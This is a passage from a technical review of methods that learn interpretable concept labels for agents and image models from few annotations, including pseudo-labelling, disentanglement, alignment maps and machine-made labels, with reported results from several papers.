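| State 5 mislabelled | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, correct labels give the right value in every state. Mislabelling state 5 also makes states 4 and 6 wrong, as it does with the nearest-neighbour method. In a larger set with 100 labels and 10,000 states, each label determines about 99 pseudo-labels on average, so one wrong label produces roughly a hundred training examples with the same wrong value. A regularised classifier can avoid fitting a single wrong label, but a flexible network can easily fit a region of a hundred.

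Using more neighbours doesn't reliably solve the problem. Giving each state the majority value of its three nearest labelled states gets states 4 and 6 right but states 7 and 9 wrong. Even when all four labels are correct, this rule marks states 10 and 12 as closed, because only one label is "open" and the others outvote it. Averaging over many neighbours protects against occasional wrong labels, but it also tends to erase rare values.

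The annotator's labels alone don't show where the mistake is. If an experimenter hides each label in turn and predicts it from the others, the predictions in this example contradict all four labels, including the three correct ones. The intermediate values are more useful because they show that the labels conflict between states 2 and 8. One more label, for state 4, would then give good reason to doubt the label on state 5, which is the wrong one.

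For an agent, the graph can connect consecutive frames as well as similar latents, leaving out any connection that crosses a toggle action. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) applies related ideas to medical diagnosis, using a hypergraph, in which a single connection can join more than two items.

### Consistency training

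Consistency training need not assign any labels to the unlabelled states. It alters each state slightly and penalises the classifier if its prediction changes:

$$L=L_{\text{labelled}}+\frac{\lambda}{|U|}\sum_{s\in U}\left(g(s)-g(\tilde s)\right)^2$$

U is the set of unlabelled states, s̃ is the altered version of s, and g gives the predicted probability of "open". If g is 0.9 for a frame and 0.6 for the same frame with dimmer colours, that frame's penalty is 0.09 before weighting.

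Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, summarise how the best-known versions differ. The Π-model perturbs both the input and the network. Temporal ensembling combines predictions from different points in training. Mean teacher averages the network's weights over time, and FixMatch turns high-confidence predictions into pseudo-labels.

The alteration must leave the concept's value unchanged, and whether it does depends on the concept. Mirroring a DoorKey picture has no effect on "door open", but it changes the agent's x position and swaps "can step left" with "can step right". Cropping the picture may remove the door. An experimenter could also use the next frame as the altered version, but if the door opens between the two frames, the penalty would push together two predictions that should differ.

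A classifier that always outputs "closed" has no consistency penalty, so only the labelled examples of an open door add to its loss. If there are just three of these and λ is large, training may produce this classifier. The labelled set therefore needs enough examples of the rare value before consistency training can help.

### Nearest neighbours and heatmaps in a concept bottleneck

Hu and colleagues combined nearest-neighbour pseudo-labels with a concept bottleneck in a method called SSCBM, which they tested only on image datasets, not on agents. SSCBM builds on a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. For each concept, the network computes one vector for presence and another for absence, then mixes them according to the predicted probability that the concept is present. A final layer predicts the image's class from the mixed vectors.

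For images with concept labels, SSCBM compares the predicted concepts with the true ones during training. For images without these labels, it produces two sets of pseudo-labels and trains the network to make them agree.

The first set comes from similar images. An image encoder turns every image into a feature vector Ω(x), and the method computes the cosine distance from each unlabelled image x to each labelled image x′:

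$$\text{dist}(x,x')=1-\frac{\Omega(x)\cdot\Omega(x')}{\lVert\Omega(x)\rVert\,\lVert\Omega(x')\rVert}$$

One method gives an unlabelled image a pseudo-label for each concept by averaging the labels of the two nearest labelled images, weighted by the reciprocal of each image's distance. If the distances are 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so a concept present only in the nearer image gets a pseudo-label of 0.75.

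The second set comes from heatmaps. The method compares a concept's vector with the image features at each location, which gives a map of where the image resembles the concept. It averages the map into a single score and counts the concept as present if the score exceeds 0.6. The purpose is to make a concept such as "brown wing" depend on the wing and not on some other part of the picture. The total loss is

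$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1L_c+\lambda_2L_{\text{align}}$$

where L_task is the error on the image's class, L_c is the error on the labelled concepts, and L_align is the disagreement between the two sets of pseudo-labels. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 1 and 0.1.

The four datasets contain 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species (112 concepts), 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals (85 concepts), 10,298 microscope images of white blood cells in five classes (31 concepts), and 1,011 cases of skin lesions in five diagnostic categories (19 concepts). The table gives the percentage of concept values that the model got right, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the result for the better of two models trained with concept labels for every image.

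| Dataset | One image per class | 5% labelled | 10% | 15% | 20% | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 96.4 |
| Animals | 85.1 | 95.4 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| Blood cells | 91.5 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| Skin lesions | 66.6 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 76.5 | 77.2 |

The fractions are approximate because the number of labelled images per class is rounded up. For birds, "10 per cent" means three images of each species, or 600 of the 4,796 training images, which is 12.5 per cent.

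With 10 per cent labelled, concept accuracy was on average 2.4 percentage points below that of a fully labelled concept embedding model. The loss was larger on birds, where the error rate was 9.1 per cent instead of 3.6, and accuracy at naming the species fell from 79.8 to 67.7 per cent.

#### What the comparison leaves open

SSCBM also had the class label of every training image, which an agent's states don't have. In the animal dataset, concepts are defined per category, so every zebra has the same 85 values. Once an annotator has labelled one image from each of the 50 categories, the class labels are enough to fill in the correct concept values for every other training image. The near-perfect result for animals is therefore little evidence of how much unlabelled images can contribute without class labels. Hu and colleagues say that the method extends to data without class labels, but their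 experiments don't test this.

The SSCBM paper also doesn't report results for a model trained only on the images with concept labels. All but one of the semi-supervised baselines use the same nearest-neighbour pseudo-labels. The exception takes its concepts from a language model and has no concept accuracy to compare. It is therefore unclear how much of SSCBM's accuracy comes from the unlabelled images.

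Removing parts of the method on three of the datasets gives some indication of which ones matter. Without the heatmap pseudo-labels, concept accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points on birds, 33 to 36 on blood cells and 12 to 20 on skin lesions. It also stopped improving with more labels, and on birds it stayed between 80.6 and 80.9 per cent at every labelled fraction. Removing the nearest-neighbour pseudo-labels lowered accuracy much less, by 1 to 4 points with one labelled image per class and by at most about 2 points with 20 per cent labelled. On birds with 10 per cent labelled, accuracy rose slightly. Hu and colleagues describe both parts as indispensable, but their results support this only for the heatmaps.

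They also acknowledge that semi-supervised methods work better when the data distribution is smooth. Photographs of birds fit this assumption better than an agent's frames do, because two birds that look almost the same usually have the same wing colour. The heatmaps could be useful for an agent if they made "door open" depend on the part of the picture that shows the door. But averaging a heatmap over the whole picture may dilute a concept that occupies a single square.

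### Separating factors first and naming them afterwards

The second route starts by learning a disentangled representation, in which each number represents one factor of the scene, such as an object's position or colour. If this works without labels, a person needs only enough labels to match each number to a concept.

Matching a representation to human concepts requires labels or further assumptions. Suppose an object's horizontal and vertical positions vary independently and follow the same normal distribution. Its positions along the two diagonals are then independent and follow that distribution too. Unlabelled pictures fit both descriptions equally well, so we can't tell from them that people think in terms of horizontal and vertical position rather than diagonals. Locatello and co-workers proved that the same problem arises with other factors.

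In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) then tested how far a few labels could resolve this ambiguity. They trained more than 52,000 models on four sets of simple images, such as toy objects photographed from different angles. Each model had either 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and each label normally gave the values of all the factors in one image. Depending on the dataset, 100 images made up between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of the data.

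The researchers first used labels only to choose among trained models. They trained 36 versions of each method without labels, varying the settings and the random starting weights, then used the labelled images to score how well each had separated the factors. One score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the most informative latent number contains about a factor than the second most informative. With 100 labelled images, this score ranked the models in much the same order as a test on 10,000 images. A score that required training a classifier was less reliable, because one factor had 183 values and 100 examples were too few to learn them.

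They then used 90 per cent of the labelled images for training and kept the rest for choosing models. The loss was

$$L=L_{\text{unsup}}+\gamma\sum_{i}\text{BCE}\big(\sigma(r_i(x)),z_i\big)$$

L_unsup covers all images and includes the error in reconstructing them. BCE is cross-entropy, z_i is the true value of factor i scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and r_i(x) is the i-th latent number. Because this loss ties the i-th latent number to factor i, it identifies the factors as well as separating them. With 100 labelled images, training with labels did better than using them only for selection in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. In the results shown for one of the datasets, models trained on the labelled images alone did worse than those that also used unlabelled ones. The SSCBM experiments don't include this comparison.

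Imprecise labels reduced the benefit of training only a little. Training with 100 labels still did better in 64.8 per cent of comparisons when the labels had at most five distinct values per factor, and in 67.5 per cent when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being random. When only two factors were labelled, the two uses of labels tied, but training did better in 62.6 per cent of comparisons once there were 1,000 labelled images. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer precisely. For an agent, this would mean recording its rough position and several other concepts before measuring its position exactly.

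The experiments assume that the factors vary independently, which is rarely true of the states an agent visits. In DoorKey, the agent needs the key to open the door. If it spends a third of an episode without the key, a third with the key but the door closed, and a third with the key and the door open, then "has key" and "door open" have a correlation of 0.5. A method that looks for independent factors may mix the two to remove this correlation.

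### Matching recovered variables to concepts

Causal representation learning drops the assumption of independence. It models an observation as X = f(G) + noise, where the hidden variables G may influence each other, and tries to recover G. To do this, it relies on other information, such as how the variables change over time or which of them an action affects. Even then, the order and scale of the recovered variables are usually unknown. In DoorKey, the third recovered number might be the agent's x position with left and right reversed, and the output would not show this.

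Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, use a small number of labels to solve this last step. They learn an alignment map from the recovered variables M to the concepts C:

$$C_i=T_i\left(M_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

The permutation π determines which variable belongs to concept i, and the function T_i converts that variable's values. With 12 concepts there are 479 million permutations, but a standard matching algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

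The method first expands each recovered variable into p features, for example the variable itself, or a set of curves called splines if the conversion isn't a straight line. It then predicts each concept from the features of all d variables at once, using a regression called the Group Lasso:

$$\hat\beta_i=\arg\min_\beta\ \frac1n\lVert \mathbf C_i-\Phi\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt p\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lVert\beta^j\rVert$$

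Φ contains the features of the n labelled examples, 𝐂_i contains their labels for concept i, and β^j contains the coefficients for variable j. The penalty tends to set all of a variable's coefficients to zero together, so ideally only one variable remains for each concept. The variable with the largest coefficients is the best candidate, and the matching step assigns each concept a different variable.

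#### How many labels the theorem asks for

The guarantee depends on four assumptions.

- The representation learning step has recovered the true variables perfectly, apart from their order and scales.
- Each concept corresponds to one variable. A more general version allows a concept to depend on a group of variables.
- The features can express the conversion exactly, and the labels contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.
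- Features of different variables are almost uncorrelated. Their correlation can be at most 1/(14a) for some a > 1, so it must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. With more than one feature per variable, some of the limits are stricter still.

The number of labelled examples that is enough to estimate the coefficients to within an error E is then

$$n\ge\frac{64c^2\sigma^2\left(p+\sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)}+8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2},\qquad c=1+\frac{24}{7(a-1)}$$

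and the result holds for all d concepts together with probability at least 1 − δ. To find the right permutation, E has to be smaller than half the size of the true coefficients.

One example has 12 concepts, one feature per variable, coefficients of size 1, a noise level of 0.1 and a 95 per cent guarantee. If a = 2, the correlations can't exceed 0.036, and the formula gives about 2,600 labelled states, each with all 12 concept values. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of labelled states, but doubling the number of concepts to 24 raises it by only about 12 per cent, because d appears inside a logarithm.

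For an agent, the correlation limit is the hardest condition to meet. In the earlier example, the correlation of 0.5 between "has key" and "door open" is seven times the limit. The assumption of normally distributed noise also suits a position better than a yes-or-no concept. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a typical set of on-policy states, although the method may still work there.

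A second version of the method replaces the fixed features with kernels, which measure the similarity between examples and can represent a much wider range of conversions. Its guarantee is only asymptotic. As the number of labels n grows without limit, the probability of finding the right permutation approaches 1, provided that λ shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√n, as n^(−1/4) does. The guarantee doesn't specify how many labels are enough, so an experimenter can't use it to decide whether to buy 100 or 10,000.

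#### Matching takes few labels, but accuracy levels off

Fokkema and colleagues tested the alignment on representations from several existing methods. One dataset consists of artificial time series with ten hidden variables, scrambled by a random neural network. Another contains rendered images of objects whose position, rotation and lighting change over time. The table shows results for the linear version, averaged over 50 runs. "Mismatched" is the share of concepts matched to the wrong variable, and R² is the share of a concept's variance that the matched variable predicts. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

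| Data and representation | Measure | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | Mismatched | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | R² | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Time series, iVAE | Mismatched | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | R² | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | Mismatched | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
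| | R² | −0.35 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Images, iVAE | Mismatched | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | R² | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

With a good representation, 20 labels were enough to match all ten variables, far fewer than the formula suggests. On the same time series, the weaker iVAE representation needed 1,000 labels to reduce mismatches to 2 per cent. The method also worked on artificial data with higher correlations than the theorem allows.

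Labels can identify the right variable, but its values may still be inaccurate because labels can't add information that the variable lacks. For iVAE on the time series, R² stayed below 0.3 even with 10,000 labels and no mismatches. If accuracy levels off after 100 labels, an experimenter should therefore try a better representation or a more flexible conversion before collecting more labels.

More flexible conversions helped on the images, but they needed more labels. With CITRIS-VAE and 100 labels, the kernel version mismatched 15 per cent of concepts and the linear version 3 per cent. With 1,000 labels, both matched every concept correctly, and the kernel version had an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for the linear version. A neural network that predicted all the concepts from each part of the representation reached an R² of 0.59, but took about 100 times as much computing time.

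This route could suit agents because their actions provide information about which variables change together. Toggling a door, for instance, affects the door but not the agent's position. However, the representation learning methods in these experiments train a new encoder on observations, so the resulting concepts describe the state rather than what the agent's own network has encoded. To ground the agent's own representations, an experimenter would have to train its policy on the recovered variables or show that its latents already separate in the same way.

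### Agent trajectories and world models

Few studies seem to extend a small set of concept labels across an agent's own trajectories. Recent work combines labelled and unlabelled trajectories, but the labels usually record something other than concepts.

The closest case is a world model, which predicts how an environment will develop. *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one to generate the video that two players see in Minecraft. The model carries a set of latent vectors, called registers, from one moment to the next. In the semi-supervised experiment, 1,000 video clips came with a bird's-eye view of the scene, and the registers were trained to predict features of that view. Up to 10,000 other clips had no such view and were used only to train the video generator.

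Adding the 10,000 unlabelled clips raised the overall score from 63.2 to 90.3. This score is the accuracy of the generated events, as judged by a vision-language model, divided by a measure of how unrealistic the images look. Accuracy changed very unevenly across the test categories, rising from 21.9 to 84.3 per cent for memory but falling from 75.0 to 65.6 per cent for a category called grounding. The grounding scores are all multiples of 1/32, so if the test has 32 cases, the fall is only three cases. More importantly, the experiment scores the video, not the registers' predictions of the bird's-eye view, so it doesn't show whether unlabelled clips made the registers a more accurate record of the scene.

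Other studies extend action labels. *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) starts with a few robot trajectories that include actions and many that contain only images and instructions. After initial training on the complete trajectories, a teacher copy of the policy helps a student copy learn from pseudo-labelled actions. Alles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories*, instead learn a shared representation of recorded actions and actions inferred from observations, so that a single world model can train on both. Success with action labels doesn't guarantee success with concept labels, because concept labels describe the robot's situation rather than what it did.

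*Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation* (2025) uses labels that are somewhat closer to concepts. In a few trajectories, people mark short segments in which the agent carries out a single instruction, and a model learns to find and label such segments in long unlabelled trajectories. The model therefore has to locate where one segment ends and another begins. A concept labeller for agents would need the same ability, because a label such as "door closed" can be safely copied to later states only until the door opens.

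## Who supplies the labels, and what their errors do

A method that extends each label to a hundred unlabelled states also extends the annotator's mistakes to them. Most experiments on agents avoid this because a program with access to the true state supplies the labels. Ye and colleagues call their main condition perfect human annotation, but programs supplied all of its labels, with a little noise in the object positions for Boxing.

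### Few of the annotators are people

Other studies also replace human annotators. Bobu and colleagues simulated the answers to their robot's questions, and Sreedharan and colleagues asked students to propose concepts but used scripts for the labelling. In the chess study by Lomasov and colleagues, however, players rated above 2200 labelled the 240 Chess960 positions.

Some concepts are easy for a program to label but nearly impossible for a person. PixelCartPole requires exact numbers, such as the cart's velocity, which nobody can read off a picture. Ye and colleagues note that some quantities in Pong can be inferred only from several frames. A person could give a rough answer, such as "moving left quickly", but the concept would then be a category with a few values, and results for the exact number would no longer apply.

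Other concepts have no agreed boundary. Bobu and colleagues' program counted an object as "near" within 0.3 metres, while one person might draw the line at 0.2 and another at 0.4. To measure such disagreement, an experimenter can have two people label the same states and compute Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of states on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each marks the door as closed in 90 per cent of states, and they agree on 90 per cent. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82 per cent, so kappa is only 0.44. If two people can't agree on a concept, a classifier's error on it partly measures whose labels it learned from.

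Speed is less of an obstacle when the budget is small, as in DoorKey. But LICORICE's Pong budget would take about 14 hours to label, which makes fatigue a realistic concern, and Ye and colleagues cite it as a reason not to rely on human annotators. Fatigue could be especially harmful in LICORICE because the states that the most capable policies visit are labelled last, so a tiring annotator would make the most mistakes on the states that matter most to the finished agent. An experimenter can check for this by mixing a few already labelled states into each new batch and seeing whether the labels change.

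### Two annotators with the same error rate

Suppose again that a DoorKey agent spends a third of its time without the key, a third with the key and the door closed, and a third with the key and the door open. One annotator gives the wrong answer for "door open" in a random third of states. Another misunderstands the concept and answers "open" whenever the agent has the key. Both are wrong in a third of states, but their labels have very different effects.

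The first annotator makes random errors. If η is the chance of a wrong label and p is the true probability that the door is open, the labels train the classifier to predict

$$q=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

With η = 1/3, a classifier that fits these labels well outputs 2/3 for an open door and 1/3 for a closed one, so a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the right answer every time. The errors make the classifier less confident, and because they multiply the difference between the two outputs by 1 − 2η, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as it would without errors. It needs 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10 per cent, 4 times at 25 per cent and 9 times at a third.

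The second annotator's errors are systematic. The labels match "has key" perfectly, so adding more of them produces a better classifier for "has key", which is still wrong about the door in a third of states. Asking several people doesn't necessarily help. If three annotators each make independent mistakes in 10 per cent of states, a majority vote is wrong in only 2.8 per cent, but voting doesn't correct a misunderstanding they all share.

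Random errors can also have a systematic effect if most of them are in the same direction. Suppose an annotator labels open doors 1 and closed doors 0, and never mislabels a closed door but labels a random 60 per cent of open doors as closed. The average label for an open door is then 0.4, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 learns to output "closed" everywhere. Random errors cause this problem when they move the average label for a kind of state to the wrong side of the cut-off.

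The rule of thumb also helps explain why Bobu and colleagues' classifiers became much worse when 25 per cent of the labels were flipped at random. By this rule, 500 labels with that error rate are about as useful as 125 correct ones.

### What machine labels cost in image classification

Vision-language models can label images far more cheaply than people can. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examined how errors in these labels affect image classifiers. To build a post-hoc concept bottleneck, one fits probes to a trained network's latents, then trains a final classifier on the probes' outputs. The machine-made labels used to train the probes are called surrogate labels.

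Let f(x) be the latent of image x, c\*(x) the true value of a concept and c̃(x) the surrogate label. Once training on the surrogate labels has finished, the gradient of the loss on the true labels is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x)\right)f(x)\right]$$

If this average is zero, the probe is also optimal for the true concept. The average is zero when the surrogate labels are correct, or when their errors are uncorrelated with the latent. It isn't zero if, for example, the labelling model outputs "boat" whenever it detects water. The latent also encodes water, so the errors are correlated with it, and the probe can learn to predict "boat" from water.

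Randomly flipped yes-or-no labels don't strictly meet the condition, because the error depends on whether the concept is present. A flip can only lower the label of a present concept or raise the label of an absent one. These errors pull predictions towards 0.5 but not past it.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared both kinds of error on synthetic images of single objects, each with a shape, a colour and a texture. In one condition, they flipped 25 per cent of the true labels at random. In the others, the labels came from one of three models: CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text; DINOv3, an image model; or Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text. The fixed rule in the last column of the table is an ideal classifier designed for correct concepts.

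| Source of labels | Concept accuracy against training labels | Concept accuracy against the truth | Task accuracy, trained final classifier | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, 25% flipped | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

An experimenter who had only the training labels would choose DINOv3, because its concepts agree best with the labels they were trained on, but those concepts are right only 58 per cent of the time. The randomly flipped labels score among the worst on this agreement but produce by far the best concepts. Task accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the final classifier adapts to whatever the probes output. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, random projections of the latents gave nearly the same task accuracy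 as an equal number of named concepts.

With labels from Grounding DINO, concept accuracy was 85 per cent, but the fixed rule barely beat guessing, which would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The detector had been trained on natural photographs and seldom recognised concepts in images of geometric shapes on a white background. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a probe can be fairly accurate while missing the few that are present.

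Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by the average correlation between their errors and the latents. Grounding DINO has the lowest correlation, at 0.142, but CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155) are close behind. Such small differences are a weak basis for choosing a model, especially when Grounding DINO's concepts are almost useless to the fixed rule. Computing the correlation also requires true labels, which could be used to measure misses and false alarms directly.

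Correct labels can mislead too if they come from a different kind of image. Probes trained on abstract patterns with the same named properties were 98 per cent accurate on those patterns but only 77 per cent on the target images, and the fixed rule scored only 0.21. To predict such a drop without target labels, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets of latents. If its error is ε, the estimated difference between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of image sets, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the probes' actual errors. For an agent, the same test could compare the labelled states with those the current policy visits. A large difference would suggest that new labels are needed.

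### GPT-4o as the annotator in LICORICE

Ye and colleagues also ran LICORICE with labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model. Whenever the algorithm requested a label, they sent GPT-4o the picture with written instructions, for example to report an object's coordinates. The table compares GPT-4o's error with that of the concept network trained on its labels. They measured both errors on the same episodes, but checked GPT-4o on only 50 randomly chosen observations to limit the cost.

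| Environment | GPT-4o's error | Trained network's error | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.30 | 0.31 | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.13 | 0.13 | 88% |
| PixelCartPole (mean squared error) | 0.24 | 0.25 | under 25% |
| Boxing | 0.82 | 0.98 | under 25% |
| Pong | 0.87 | 0.73 | under 25% |

GPT-4o's mistakes in DynamicObstacles were probably systematic. When the network was trained on correct labels for 300 states, the same number GPT-4o labeled, its concept error rounded to 0.00, so that many states were enough to learn these concepts. When it was trained on GPT-4o's labels, its error matched GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o's mistakes had been random, the network should have averaged many of them out and become more accurate than its labels.

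In DoorKey, reward rose and concept error fell as GPT-4o supplied more labels. In some other environments both measures fluctuated, which Ye and colleagues attribute to errors in the additional labels. Boxing and Pong were hard for GPT-4o to label, partly because their concepts have hundreds of possible values.

The DoorKey agent earned 83 per cent of the maximum reward even though nearly a third of its concept values were wrong. Its policy had adapted to the wrong values, as in the Random-Q runs, but those values would often mislead someone reading the concepts to find out what the agent had perceived.

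GPT-4o is now two years old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Comparing an annotator's error with the error of the network trained on its labels is still useful with any model.

### Robots that learn from machine-made labels

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model to label the data in a study on a real robot arm. The arm carries out household tasks, such as heating bread or brewing coffee, by choosing from a list of skills. A fixed image network turns each camera picture into 512 numbers, a linear layer turns these into concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and a decision tree uses the concepts to choose the next skill. The skills were trained by reinforcement learning, but the concept layer and the tree learn from recorded expert choices.

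A language model proposed the concepts, and Wen and colleagues removed any that were ambiguous or not visible. GPT-5.1 then labeled each remaining concept 1 or 0 in a picture. The researchers requested labels only for the first of every 50 frames recorded after a skill began, and copied them to the other 49. At ten frames per second, this assumes that nothing relevant changes for about five seconds. If a fridge door opens during that time, every later frame in the group is wrongly labeled as showing a closed door. The researchers acknowledge that such mismatches occur but found that the shortcut worked well in practice.

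GPT-5.1's instructions to be strict and answer 0 when uncertain could also cause systematic errors. They probably made it miss present concepts more often than it reported absent ones. Such one-sided errors, like those of the annotator who overlooks open doors, can make a classifier predict "absent" too often.

The table gives the average completion rate, the share of a task's skill choices that the system gets right before its first mistake. All versions also received information from the previous step.

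| Task | Pictures labelled by GPT-5.1 | CLIP labels, linear classifier | Grounding DINO labels, linear classifier | GPT-5.1 labels, linear classifier | GPT-5.1 labels, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 45 | 34% | 56% | 100% | 95% |
| Heating bread | 35 | 12% | 29% | 80% | 85% |
| Preparing cola | 45 | 36% | 25% | 87% | 95% |
| Brewing coffee | 55 | 13% | 17% | 18% | 37% |

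The three linear versions differ mainly in their labels, so the large gaps on the first three tasks suggest that GPT-5.1's labels were much better. A separate test supports this: when the researchers kept the decision tree but replaced GPT-5.1's labels with CLIP scores, performance fell substantially on all four tasks. Coffee remained difficult even with GPT-5.1's labels. Its concepts include whether a cup contains dark liquid, and the researchers warn that labels from vision-language models may be unreliable for such subtle details.

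Completion rate is only an indirect measure of label quality, partly because training also rewards the concept layer for predicting the right skill. Giving skill prediction more weight raised completion on the coffee task from 44 to 80 per cent, with the best tree depth for each setting. Some of that gain may have come from concept values moving away from their labels.

The decision tree also sets its own cut-offs. In one case, "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, which most people would read as "yes", but the tree's cut-off was 0.578, so the value counted as "no". As a result, the tree's output was to open the microwave when the correct action was to close it. Raising that single value to 1 corrected the output.

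GPT-5.1 labelled 180 pictures in total, and at this scale machine labels save little human time. A person taking ten seconds per picture could have labelled them all in half an hour, or checked a large share of GPT-5.1's labels in less time.

Mao and colleagues needed far more labels, because their reinforcement learning agent used an object mask at every training step. They scored the machine-made masks by intersection over union, which is the area a mask shares with the true mask divided by the area the two cover together. The average was 0.910 for a task in which the arm lifts a block, 0.657 for a switch, 0.228 for a microwave, 0.170 for a cabinet and 0.007 for a knob. On the knob task, the image model often marked the wrong object or nothing.

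The agent still learned to turn the knob better than any baseline did, so its success isn't evidence that its latents represented the knob accurately. The masks used in training may have been somewhat better or worse than the measured ones, because the researchers tracked a mask from the first frame in training but measured overlap on separately processed pictures.

They also tested random errors by flipping pixels in the true masks, and reported a success rate of at least 70 per cent on every task even when the masks were 25 per cent accurate. A mask with 75 per cent of its pixels flipped is the negative of one with 25 per cent flipped, so it contains the same information, and the test is less demanding than it sounds. A mask with exactly half its pixels flipped contains no information. The experiment included that level too, and if the agent did well there, it didn't need accurate masks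 to succeed.

The design limits the damage a wrong mask can do. During training, each mask provides a target and an exploration reward. The number of pixels it marks also determines which of two learned vectors the policy receives, one for when the object is visible and one for when it isn't. A wrong mask can therefore select the wrong vector, but the network computes both vectors from a picture that doesn't include the mask. When the researchers instead added the masks to the picture as an extra channel, success on the switch task fell as low as 30 per cent at the same error level. A concept bottleneck is more exposed to label errors in this respect, because the policy acts only on the predicted concepts.

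### A few human labels on a pretrained model's latents

Debole and colleagues' method takes only the latents from a pretrained model and trains on expert labels for a few hundred images. It doesn't use the pretrained model's labels, although its name, "vision-plus-human-guided concept bottleneck model," suggests that people correct them. The expert labels came from existing datasets, not from people answering queries during the experiment.

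For each concept, a Gaussian process predicts the value for a new image from labelled images with similar latents. The similarity between latents z and z′ is

$$k(z,z')=\alpha^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where α² is the maximum similarity and ℓ sets how quickly it fades with distance. The process also gives a variance for each prediction. In the basic version with a single, noise-free label at distance d, the variance is α²(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). This is zero at the labelled image, 63 per cent of its maximum at a distance of ℓ and 98 per cent at 2ℓ.

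The active version requests labels where this variance is high. In the basic version, the variance depends on where the labelled images lie, not on their labels. A wrong label therefore reduces the uncertainty around it as much as a correct one would, and does not lead the method to request more labels in that region.

The experiments started with 40 fully labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table gives macro F1 for the concepts, averaged over three runs. "Machine labels only" is the best of three methods that use no human concept labels, and "DINO" means latents from DINOv3.

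| Dataset | Images labelled | Machine labels only | CLIP, active | CLIP, random | DINO, active | DINO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A small number of human labels beat machine labels on every dataset. The benefit of actively choosing what to label is much less clear. Debole and colleagues conclude that active choice finds more useful labels for both kinds of latent, but by the end of the budget it beat random choice only with CLIP, by 0.01 to 0.03. With DINO, it matched random choice on birds and did worse on the other three datasets. The experiment had only three runs, so these small differences may be due to chance.

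The Gaussian process may also matter less than the labels. A linear probe on DINO latents did about as well on faces and skin lesions. The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives a concept an 80 per cent probability, the concept is present about 80 per cent of the time. The Gaussian process had a calibration error between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets, where 0 is perfect. Linear probes on CLIP latents scored 0.02 on rendered shapes but 0.28 on faces and 0.23 on birds.

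The budget is also larger than it seems from the number of images. Each bird has 112 concepts, so 340 images require 38,080 concept values. At half a second per value, an annotator would need more than five hours.

### Spending human labels on a check

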